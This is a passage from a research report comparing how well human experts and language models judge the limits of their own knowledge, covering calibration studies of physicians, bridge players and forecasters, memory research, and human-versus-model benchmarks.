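Physicians judging pneumonia had nearly the opposite problem, since their judgments were informative but badly calibrated. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (2009, first published in 1981), Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead followed physicians as they treated outpatients who might have the disease. The physicians overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they were sensitive to differences in how well symptoms predicted it, and they appeared to use the disease's overall frequency correctly.

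Some of the overestimation may reflect caution, since missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. Ideally, a cautious physician would lower the threshold for acting without inflating the probability. In *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, Christensen-Szalanski found that most physicians seemed to use a threshold above which they acted as though the patient had pneumonia. But the threshold varied greatly among physicians, so patients with the same assessed probability could receive different care.

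Ashley Meyer and colleagues asked 118 physicians to diagnose four written cases, two easier and two harder, and to rate their confidence, according to Medical Xpress' *Docs' confidence in diagnosis unrelated to diagnostic accuracy* (2013). Results were worse for the difficult diagnoses, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*.

| Cases | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence (out of 10) |
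|---|---|---|
| Easier | 55.3% | 7.2 |
| Harder | 5.8% | 6.4 |

If a rating of 10 means certainty, the physicians' confidence fell by 8 percentage points from the easier cases to the harder ones, while their accuracy fell by almost 50. They were overconfident even on the easier cases, so the hard-easy effect doesn't fully explain their overconfidence. More confident physicians also asked for fewer of the additional tests that might have revealed their mistakes.

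The study used only four written cases, two of them chosen to be hard, and physicians can re-examine real patients a few days later. But across 77 studies of diagnosis, clinicians' confidence was also not well calibrated to their accuracy, regardless of their experience.

### Bridge players and political experts

In the card game bridge, an auction commits one player, the declarer, to winning a certain number of tricks. Before play begins, each player can estimate the probability that the declarer will succeed. Gideon Keren studied these estimates in *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge* (1987) and found that expert players were almost perfectly calibrated, while amateurs were overconfident.

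Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, repeated the test with 190 amateurs at four tournaments in Warsaw, collecting 2,318 forecasts. Declarers' success rate rose by only about 35 percentage points between the lowest and highest forecasts, from about 40% when players had called success impossible or very unlikely to about 75% when they had called it certain or almost certain.

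Wishful thinking doesn't seem to explain this, because declarers, who want the contract to succeed, and their opponents, who want it to fail, made similar forecasts on average. At two of the tournaments, three randomly chosen players could win up to 200 zloty (about €46) depending on their Brier scores, but forecasts there were no better. The incentive was weak and the tournaments used different hands, so larger rewards could still have an effect.

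Political experts did badly too. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people whose work was to advise or comment on politics and economics. About 15% of the events they considered impossible or nearly impossible happened, and about a quarter of the events they considered certain did not.

### When is calibration good?

A common explanation is that people become well calibrated when they judge many similar cases and soon learn the outcomes. The table applies this explanation to the five groups.

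| Group | Similar cases | When they learn the outcome | Usually state a probability? | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | Daily | Within days | Yes | Good |
| Expert bridge players | Many per session | Within minutes | No | Good |
| Amateur bridge players | Many per session | Within minutes | No | Poor |
| Physicians | Varies by condition | Often late or never | Rarely | Poor |
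| Political experts | Few | Months or years later | Rarely | Poor |

The explanation fits forecasters, physicians and political experts, but not amateur bridge players, who get fast and unambiguous feedback and are still poorly calibrated. This is possibly because the feedback is about the contract, not their forecast. Krawczyk and Wilamowski note that players rarely make such forecasts explicitly and never announce them before the end of play. An amateur may remember that a contract failed without noticing that a quarter of the contracts they considered certain fail. A weather forecaster who writes down "90%" every time can check how often those forecasts were right.

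That can't be the whole explanation, since expert players don't normally write down their forecasts either. They have played far more hands, and they may look more closely at their misjudgments because good bidding depends on these probabilities. They may also be better at analysing a hand, so comparing them with amateurs can't separate practice at judging uncertainty from skill at the game.

Feedback can also make experts more overconfident. Newswise's *Expertise as a Liability?* (2022) describes six studies, including an analysis of stock market predictions by chief financial officers. After learning they had been wrong, experts were more likely than novices to make overconfident predictions. The researchers, Kim and Kang, attribute this to a threat to the experts' identity. According to Rutgers' *Expertise as a Liability?*, the effect was weaker when participants first wrote a short paragraph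 about their important values, and experts then learned from the negative feedback. Feedback therefore helps only if experts are willing to use it, which may be easier for weather forecasters because one wet day after a 20% forecast doesn't prove them wrong.

### Are experts better than other people?

Whether experts are overconfident depends partly on what "overconfident" means. In their review *Are experts overconfident?* (2023), Sanchez and Dunning separate several meanings: giving ranges that are too narrow to contain the truth, overrating one's chance of being right, and overrating oneself compared with others. The few studies of how experts rate themselves against others found that experts tend to underrate themselves, but studies that use economic models find them overconfident.

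Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, compared experts with nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Participants answered questions and rated their confidence. ACSH's commentary on the study, *‘Trust Me, I'm an Expert’*, quotes a true-or-false question about whether, according to science, average air temperature has risen by about 3.1°C in 100 years.

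Experts were less overconfident than nonexperts overall and more confident in their correct answers. But they were at least as confident in their wrong answers, and their resolution was similarly low. An invented example shows how these results can be compatible. An expert gets 80 of 100 questions right, with 90% confidence in the right answers and 80% in the wrong ones. The expert's average confidence is 88%, which is 8 points too high. A nonexpert who gets 60 right and always states 75% confidence is overconfident by 15 points. The expert is less overconfident overall, mostly because of knowing more, but is more confident when wrong.

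### How people know that they don't know

People often sense that they know something even when they can't recall it, which psychologists call a feeling of knowing. In 1965 Joseph Hart asked students general-knowledge questions. When they couldn't recall an answer, he had them judge whether they would recognise it, then gave them a multiple-choice test. They chose the right answer more often when they had expected to recognise it, so the feeling was evidence of what was in memory.

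Koriat (1993) argues from three experiments that the feeling of knowing an answer depends on how much relevant information comes to mind when a person tries to retrieve it, whether or not that information is correct. He rejects the view that an internal monitor detects whether the answer is stored. In his account, the feeling is usually accurate because most of what people remember about a topic is correct. It fails when a question brings plausible but wrong information to mind.

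Later work supports this account. Asher Koriat found that on misleading questions, feelings of knowing were unrelated or negatively related to whether people later recognised the answer. Other researchers have strengthened the feeling by showing people words from the question in advance, which did not help them remember the answer.

A feeling of knowing takes some searching, but people can reject many questions almost at once. Few people need to search their memory to realize they don't know what Napoleon ate on his tenth birthday. Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey proposed in 1981 that people first check quickly for anything relevant and say "don't know" immediately if they find nothing. If they do find something, they take longer to answer because they have to examine it. In their experiments, participants learned facts about fictional people, including statements that a particular fact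 was unknown. Participants were slower to answer "don't know" when they had learned that a fact was unknown than when they had learned nothing about it. *Controlled Processes in Voluntary Remembering* (Koriat, Goldsmith and Halamish, 2008) also treats the decision whether to search memory as a separate early stage of remembering.

People can therefore say "I don't know" quickly only when they recall nothing relevant. Experts might find this harder in their own field, because almost any question will remind them of something.

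### Choosing which answers to give

*Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) is the most thorough study of how people use their confidence. In its model, people retrieve their best answer, judge how likely it is to be correct, and give it only if that likelihood meets a threshold. A higher penalty for errors should raise the threshold.

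They distinguish accuracy, the share of given answers that are right, from quantity, the share of all questions that the person answers correctly. When people must answer everything, the two are equal. When people can decline, a higher threshold should raise accuracy and lower quantity. Koriat and Goldsmith simulated someone whose confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a threshold $t$, a continuous version of their simulation gives

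$$\text{quantity} = \int_t^1 p\,dp = \frac{1-t^2}{2}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{(1-t^2)/2}{1-t} = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

Without a threshold, accuracy and quantity are both 50%. Setting $t$ = 0.5 raises accuracy by 25 points, to 75%, and lowers quantity by 12.5 points, to 37.5%. Raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 adds another 20 points of accuracy but lowers quantity by 28 points. The first wrong answers can be removed with little loss of quantity because few right answers have such low confidence.

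The first experiment tested 71 undergraduates at the University of Haifa on 60 general-knowledge questions, such as the name of the first Roman emperor. One group recalled the answers and another chose from five options. Everyone first had to answer every question and state the probability of being right. They then retook the test and could skip questions. A right answer earned 1 shekel, and a wrong one cost either 1 or 10 shekels. The researchers estimated each student's threshold as the confidence level that best separated the answers the student gave from those the student withheld.

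| Test | Answered | Accuracy | Quantity | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, forced | 60 | 46.7% | 46.7% | – |
| Recall, penalty 1 | 29.5 | 76.4% | 38.0% | 0.50 |
| Recall, penalty 10 | 25.6 | 88.1% | 38.5% | 0.80 |
| Five options, forced | 60 | 63.5% | 63.5% | – |
| Five options, penalty 1 | 32.2 | 84.4% | 47.3% | 0.71 |
| Five options, penalty 10 | 28.3 | 91.1% | 43.6% | 0.88 |

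Koriat and Goldsmith found that, across both kinds of test, the higher penalty raised accuracy from 81.4% to 88.7% and lowered quantity from 44.6% to 39.1%. These figures are adjusted because the students who faced the higher penalty happened to do better on the forced test. The figures in the table are unadjusted, which is why they show no drop in quantity for the recall group.

The students were good at both steps. Their average confidence was only 3 points higher than their accuracy on the forced test, for both recall and multiple choice. A simple threshold rule accounted for 92% of their decisions to answer or skip. But they relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified. Its rank correlation with answering was 0.97 for recall and 0.93 for multiple choice, while its correlation with being right was 0.87 for recall and 0.68 for multiple choice.

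Their thresholds also rose with the penalty, as they should. The ideal threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, and 10/11, or about 0.91, for a penalty of 10. Recall students matched the first but were below the second. At the higher penalty, they gave about 23 right answers and two or three wrong ones, so their gains and losses roughly cancelled out. They may have taken more risks because the researchers had promised that nobody would have to pay back a loss.

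### When confidence misleads

The second experiment tested what happens when confidence is a poor guide. Thirty undergraduates answered 90 questions, with a penalty of 1 for each error. A third of the questions were deceptive, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", which many people confidently answer with Sydney. These questions resemble the ones in TruthfulQA. Another third were standard, and the rest were so difficult that participants rarely thought of any answer. Because the deceptive questions were harder than the standard ones, the researchers also combined standard and difficult questions into a set about as hard as the deceptive one.

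| Questions | Right when forced | Accuracy when free | Quantity when free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.9% | 75.0% | 22.3% |
| Standard and difficult, matched | 11.2% | 63.0% | 8.6% |
| Deceptive | 11.8% | 21.0% | 7.6% |

The students knew equally little about the last two sets. On the matched set, they recognised most of their bad answers and withheld them. On the deceptive set, they gave nearly four wrong answers for every right one, although they needed at least one right answer per wrong one to break even. Their estimated thresholds were similar for deceptive and standard questions (0.63 and 0.68), and they still followed their confidence closely when deciding whether to answer. They failed because their confidence was too high, averaging 32% on deceptive questions when only 12% of the answers were right.

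These results come from undergraduates at one university, most of them women. They show that ordinary people can be sensible about when to decline to answer if a penalty is clear and the questions aren't misleading, but physicians and engineers may not do the same at work, where the penalty is seldom explicit and admitting ignorance may be embarrassing.

### "Don't know" in examinations

People in professional training face the same choice in some exams. Medical progress tests give students in every year questions at the level expected of a graduate, so beginners can't answer most of them. Many of these tests deduct marks for wrong answers and offer a "don't know" option that scores zero.

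Under the scoring rule described earlier, a penalty of $c$ marks corresponds to a confidence threshold of $t = c/(1+c)$. A common penalty for a question with $k$ options is $1/(k-1)$, which gives $t = 1/k$, the chance of guessing right. With four options, the penalty is one third of a mark and the threshold is 25%, so a student who can rule out even one option should answer. One who chooses "don't know" despite being 40% sure gives up 0.4 − 0.6/3 = 0.2 marks on average. This scoring removes the reward for blind guessing, but it doesn't reward students for declining whenever they are unsure. Two students with the same knowledge can also get different marks because one is more cautious.

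*No Special K!* (2007) reports two experiments with questions from the SAT, the US college entrance test, in which the penalty for an error was either 0.25 or 4 points. By the formula above, the higher penalty raises the ideal threshold from 20% to 80%. The paper also offers an alternative to Koriat and Goldsmith's framework. The alternative is based on signal detection theory, which treats a decision as a comparison between a noisy signal and a cut-off. Both frameworks separate how well people recognise their errors from how cautious they are.

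### Claiming to know things that don't exist

Researchers can test whether people recognise their ignorance by asking them about things that nobody could know. *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), by Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning, reports such tests on several groups. In one study, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, 100 people rated their knowledge of 15 finance terms, three of them invented. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance were more likely to claim knowledge of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew.

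The effect was specific to the subject. People who felt knowledgeable about biology were especially likely to claim to know invented biological terms. Another experiment suggests that feeling like an expert causes the false claims. Bownds (2015) reports in *Overclaiming* that participants who took an easy geography quiz, which made them feel knowledgeable, were more likely to claim familiarity with nonexistent places than those who took a difficult one.

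These participants only considered themselves knowledgeable, and people's claims of expertise correlate modestly with their later performance (Larrick and Feiler, *Expertise in Decision Making*). The same three researchers examined actual knowledge in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024). They combined 17 of their own studies, compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology, and ran an experiment that manipulated expertise. People who knew more about a topic were less likely to claim knowledge of invented terms in it. This effect was modest, but it was strongest among people who felt like experts, who are otherwise the most likely to make such claims.

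Knowledgeable people also made these judgments more automatically. Those who knew less were more likely to deliberate, and may have convinced themselves that an invented term was familiar. This fits the idea of a fast "don't know", since someone who knows a field's vocabulary can quickly notice that a term isn't part of it.

The surrounding questions also affect whether people claim knowledge they don't have. OBHDP (2025), the newsletter of a journal on organisational behaviour, describes seven studies of invented terms shown alongside real ones. People were more likely to claim knowledge of an invented finance term next to the familiar terms "bond" and "debt" than next to "hurdle rate" and "realized volatility". Recognising the familiar terms led them to infer that they knew about finance and therefore probably knew the invented term too.

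Atir and colleagues found that expertise helps, which seems to conflict with Han and Dunning's finding that experts are at least as confident as nonexperts in their wrong answers. Koriat's account may explain how both could be true. An expert who knows the real terms can reject an invented one because it brings little to mind. But a false statement about global temperature brings a lot to mind, most of it correct, and this makes a wrong answer feel right. No study has yet given the same experts both kinds of question, which would test this explanation.

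## How do models and human experts compare on the same questions?

The physicians, bridge players and students described above answered different questions from the models, so comparing their results can't show who judges the limits of their knowledge better. Some researchers have given people and models the same questions, but most tested members of the public instead of experts, or didn't let anyone decline to answer.

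### What a fair comparison needs

Models and human experts should get the same questions, answer format and payoffs. Format matters because choosing an answer from a list is easier than recalling one. Payoffs matter because the penalty for an error affects when it is best to decline to answer.

A fair comparison also requires experts and models to have the same access to sources. LitQA2 is a set of multiple-choice questions about details that appear in the full text of scientific papers but not in their abstracts. On a version without the answer options, *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 scored about 8 percentage points higher with a specialised literature search than with ordinary web search. The model was the same both times, so better access to sources could easily decide a comparison between an expert and a model.

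Finally, accuracy should be compared at equal coverage, meaning when experts and models answer the same share of questions. Suppose an expert and a model are both perfectly calibrated, and out of 100 questions, each is 90% sure of 40 answers, 60% sure of 30 and 20% sure of 30. If they had to answer everything, each would get 60 right. But the expert declines to answer when less than 75% sure, while the model declines when less than 50% sure.

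| | Expert | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 60 | 30 |
| Right | 36 | 54 |
| Wrong | 4 | 16 |
| Accuracy of the answers given | 90% | 77% |
| Score, penalty 1 per error | 32 | 38 |
| Score, penalty 3 per error | 24 | 6 |

The expert and the model differ only in how confident they must be before they answer, but this makes the expert look more reliable and the model more knowledgeable. The model's threshold suits a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and the expert's suits a penalty of 3, so neither can be called too cautious or too bold unless the penalty is known. A researcher can remove the difference by ranking each side's answers by confidence and comparing the top 40, of which both would have 36 right.

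### Predicting results in neuroscience

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, the best-known comparison with experts, built from abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Each test case shows an original abstract beside a version that reports a different result, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases" throughout or swapping the roles of two brain regions. The background and methods stay the same, and the task is to pick the original.

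The 171 neuroscientists, who ranged from students to professors and had ten years' experience on average, chose correctly 63.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 15 models averaged 81.4%, and each beat the experts' average. Lack of specialist knowledge explains little of the gap, although neuroscience is a broad field and many experts were judging work outside their specialty. When the researchers counted only answers from people in the top fifth of self-rated expertise for that test case, accuracy rose only to 66.2%.

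These are old models, including Llama 2, Falcon and Galactica, and some had only 7 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. They also report that a small model trained from scratch on neuroscience papers that excluded the test items beat the experts.

The experts and the models did not respond in the same way, however. The experts read both abstracts and chose one. The researchers never asked the models to choose. They ran each abstract through the model separately and measured its perplexity, which is high when the text is improbable to the model:

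$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i})\Bigr)$$

Perplexity is 1 divided by the per-token probability described earlier, so a text with a per-token probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4. The abstract with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice, and the difference between the two perplexities counted as its confidence. The experts rated their confidence on a slider from "lower" to "higher", and the software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100.

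Luo and colleagues grouped the answers by confidence and checked whether accuracy rose from the less confident groups to the more confident ones. It did for the experts and for every model, and the paper describes both as "calibrated". In this report's terms, the result is evidence of discrimination. An expert who was right 55% of the time at a rating of 98 and 70% of the time at a rating of 99 would pass the test, despite being far too confident if those ratings were percentages. The BrainBench results therefore show that confidence was informative for both experts and models. They can't show which were more overconfident, because neither confidence measure is a probability, or which would decline more sensibly, because both had to choose an answer.

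### Combining people and models

The experts and the models found different test cases hard. The rank correlation in difficulty averaged 0.15 between a model and the experts, compared with 0.75 between two models. An expert who makes more errors overall might therefore still catch some of a model's errors.

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tested this by combining judgments with logistic regression. Leaving out a constant, the probability that abstract A is the original is

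$$P(A) = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_j w_j\,s_j\,c_j\Bigr)$$

Here $s_j$ is +1 if team member $j$ chose A and −1 if they chose B, $c_j$ is the member's confidence, and $w_j$ is a weight fitted to other test cases. Suppose a person has a weight of 1 and a more accurate model has a weight of 1.5. The person chooses A with a confidence of 2, and the model chooses B with a confidence of 0.5. The sum is (1 × 2) − (1.5 × 0.5) = 1.25, so the team chooses A with a probability of 0.78.

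If every confidence is set to 1, the sum becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the team chooses B. Without confidence ratings, a team of two would always follow the member with the larger weight when the two disagree, so it could never be more accurate than that member. Confidence ratings allow the team to follow the other member when that member is right.

The researchers formed every possible team from three Llama 2 chat models and the human experts. Adding a person improved every team of models, and a person with a model did better than two models. Without the confidence ratings, adding a person did not always help.

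Confidence made no such difference in a second task, in which people and older image classifiers identified pictures blurred by noise. The classifiers gave high probabilities to nearly all their answers, so their confidence provided little information to combine.

Yáñez and colleagues chose conditions to give people a chance to contribute. They used 100 test cases written by GPT-4, on which the gap between people and models was smaller, and left out the strongest models. They acknowledge that a model that is hardly ever wrong would gain little from a human partner, so the benefit may not extend to current models.

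### Confidence before and after a task

BrainBench measured confidence differently for people and models. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked both for the same numerical confidence estimates. Their participants were online workers, not experts, and the newest model they tested, Claude Sonnet 3.7, is now old.

In three of their five studies, participants estimated their total score before and after the task. In one, they guessed what 20 quick sketches showed. In another, they answered 22 trivia questions, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players had hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. In the third, they answered 30 questions about an unnamed university, such as which of two sports teams had better grades. The error columns show how far participants' estimates were, on average, from their own scores.

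| Task | Participant | Right | Estimate before | Estimate after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 2.95 | 2.36 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 1.47 | 3.67 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 9.10 | 13.47 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 3.51 | 3.72 |
| | GPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 3.39 | 3.42 |
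| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 4.94 | 6.65 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 2.15 | 1.44 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 2.50 | 2.07 |
| University (30) | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 | 4.84 | 4.28 |
| | GPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 6.39 | 6.62 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 | 1.57 | 3.58 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 1.08 | 1.50 |
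| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 3.98 | 3.64 |

Gemini identified fewer than one in 20 of the sketches, but afterwards it raised its estimate of its score from 10 to over 14. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's summary of the research, reports that after the task "only the humans appeared able to adjust expectations".

In the table, people's estimates clearly improved only on the sketches. On the university questions the improvement was within the range of chance, and on the trivia people lowered their estimates to 9.7, below the 11 they could expect from tossing a coin. Of the ten results for models, six got worse, one did not change and three, all from Claude models, improved. It is fair to conclude that people adjusted somewhat better on average and that the ChatGPT and Gemini models never improved, but not that models in general can't adjust.

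Averaging also hides more error in people's estimates than in the model results. On the trivia, people's average estimate beforehand was within half a question of their average score, but the typical person was wrong by 3.5 questions, because some overestimated and others underestimated. The model results come from 100 runs of the same model, which is more like questioning one person 100 times. Those runs vary much less than people do, so fewer opposite errors cancel out.

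Neither people nor models were consistently better at discrimination, which means having more confidence in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. On the sketches, people's confidence in individual answers had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.76 for ChatGPT-4. On the trivia, people's confidence was no better than chance (0.50), while Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached 0.65. On the university questions, people and models all scored between 0.52 and 0.58. The other two studies, on American football results and the Oscars, were similarly mixed.

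The results of a smaller experiment favoured people more clearly. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* (Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues, 2026) compared 87 members of the public with 87 runs of GPT-4 on general-knowledge questions about Japan.

| Format | People: right | People: confidence | GPT-4: right | GPT-4: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 73% | 72% | 87% | 95% |
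| Four options | 73% | 70% | 88% | 97% |
| No options | 52% | 56% | 78% | 93% |

People's average confidence was within 4 points of their accuracy in every format. When the options were removed, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 9 or 10 points, but its confidence fell by only 2 to 4. The comparison is not quite equal, because people answered all three formats in a fixed order and could learn from the options, whereas GPT-4 answered each question independently. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the experiment is better evidence that high accuracy does not guarantee good self-assessment than it is evidence about any model in use today.

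### Professional forecasters

Forecasting avoids several of these problems. Nobody knows the outcome when a question opens, models and humans both state probabilities, and a forecaster who has no idea can answer near 50% instead of declining. *FutureEval* is a series of such forecasting tournaments from Metaculus, a platform where people predict events. Metaculus chooses its professional forecasters from the best people on the platform.

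In spring 2026, Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with ten bots on 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. It chose the bots by their results on other questions, so they couldn't qualify through luck on the 99, and it hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts.

For yes-or-no questions, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. If the bots give an event a 50% chance, the professionals give it 60%, and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.5/0.6), or about −18.

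| Tournament | Bot team's average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer figure much too small to distinguish from zero (p = 0.935), though this doesn't prove that there is no difference. The 95% interval for spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Even at −4.87, the end unfavourable to the bots, the gap would be modest, equivalent to the professionals giving 63% to something that happened when the bots gave it 60%.

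The tie applies to teams of the best bots. In summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding weaker bots made the combined forecast much worse.

Like the Brier score, this score rewards both calibration and discrimination, so the two teams could have tied without being equally well calibrated. The spring analysis gives no calibration figures for either team.

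According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a survey of bot makers found that among the winning bots, the feature most strongly linked to success was a limit on how extreme a forecast could be (a correlation of 0.48). Under a logarithmic score, lowering a 99% forecast to 95% loses about 4 points if the event happens and gains about 161 if it doesn't, so the limit raises the average score whenever 99% forecasts are wrong more than about 2.5% of the time. The limit's link to success is indirect evidence that the underlying models were overconfident at the extremes and that the bot makers corrected for this outside the models, although makers who add such limits may also build better bots in other ways.

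Results on another benchmark, ForecastBench, are consistent with FutureEval's. The Forecasting Research Institute states its conclusion in the title *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, a company that sells their predictions, disputes this conclusion in *Not So Fast*, which argues that an AI's forecasts will move whenever the market moves if they are anchored to market prices, while superforecasters can resist overreacting to news.

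The company has an interest in the outcome, but its point about access to sources is good. If a model copies a probability from a betting market, its score partly measures the judgment of the people who bet there. The company also cites Metaculus as reporting that professionals had won every tournament "by a large margin", which isn't true of either tournament in 2026.

### When both sides can decline

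*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) comes closest to the comparison described at the start. It used LitQA2 questions to compare nine human annotators with PaperQA2, a system that searches scientific papers and answers from what it finds. It reports both precision, the share of given answers that were right, and accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. The annotators averaged 73.8% precision and 67.7% accuracy. Dividing accuracy by precision shows that they answered about 92% of the questions.

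PaperQA2 is called "superhuman" because its precision was significantly higher than the human experts', though its accuracy was about the same. Its precision was about 85% and its accuracy about 66%, as inferred from the published significance tests. For every 100 questions, the results were roughly as follows.

| | Answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 92 | 68 | 24 |
| PaperQA2 | 78 | 66 | 12 |

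PaperQA2 answered a smaller share of the questions than the annotators did, so its higher precision could partly reflect a higher threshold for answering. To match it, the annotators would have had to withhold 14 more answers, 12 of them wrong. They would have needed to be very good at telling which of their answers were wrong, since only about a quarter were. They might have managed it, because people with little reason to decline may answer despite serious doubts. But PaperQA2 gave half as many wrong answers and nearly as many right ones, so it would score higher under almost any penalty for errors.

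Other contrasts between people and models come from comparing separate studies. For example, people seem better at adjusting to a penalty, but the evidence comes from the students Koriat and Goldsmith tested, who were not experts, and from models that were given a threshold in their instructions.

The medical evidence has the same weakness, because the overconfident physicians diagnosed written cases while the better-calibrated models answered multiple-choice exam questions. The MetaMedQA results cover only models. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether a current model judges its limits better or worse than a physician would on the same cases.

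### How alike are human and machine metacognition?

Steyvers and Peters describe the similarities and differences they see in how people and models judge their own knowledge. One similarity is in how confidence might arise. Koriat theorizes that people feel certain when the possible answers they generate in their minds agree with one another. Semantic entropy measures the same kind of agreement among a model's sampled answers.

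Both also fail on questions that invite a popular wrong answer. Agreement is a useful signal for both, but a researcher collects and compares the model's samples, so this doesn't show that the model uses agreement to produce its stated confidence.

They also suggest that people and models are both overconfident and are about equally good at telling their correct answers from their incorrect ones. They cite an early version of the research by Cash and colleagues. The published results are less uniform. People were slightly underconfident about football results, as was Claude Sonnet 3.5 about trivia, and people discriminated better in some tasks and models in others.

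The claim that models have privileged access to their own workings is weaker still. It rests partly on a finding that models predict their own behaviour better than they predict another model's. But that is different from predicting whether their answers will be right, and Moran and Whiting found almost no sign of that ability in models' yes-or-no confidence.

Steyvers and Peters point out that human confidence is usually thought to depend on a separate evaluation of the mental states that led to an answer. Models may not make this evaluation unless asked. Cash and colleagues propose a related difference to explain why people sometimes adjusted their confidence after a task. They argue that people can draw on the experience of doing the task, such as how hard an answer was to recall, and that models almost certainly lack such cues.

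That may be true of conscious experience, but not of information. The features for familiar names in Gemma and Claude respond to cues much like those Koriat says produce a feeling of knowing, and can mislead in the same way. The models that Cash and colleagues tested may have had useful signals of this kind that didn't affect their estimates. The study recorded only what the models wrote, so it can't show whether they did.

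Steyvers and Peters also raise a problem for any comparison of calibration. Overstating or understating confidence can be the best policy if it is rewarded, and caution may explain some of the physicians' overestimates of pneumonia. A model may have learned to sound certain because the people who rated its answers during training preferred answers without expressions of doubt. If models and experts learned under different rewards, a difference in their stated confidence may reflect those rewards rather than how well either can tell what it knows.
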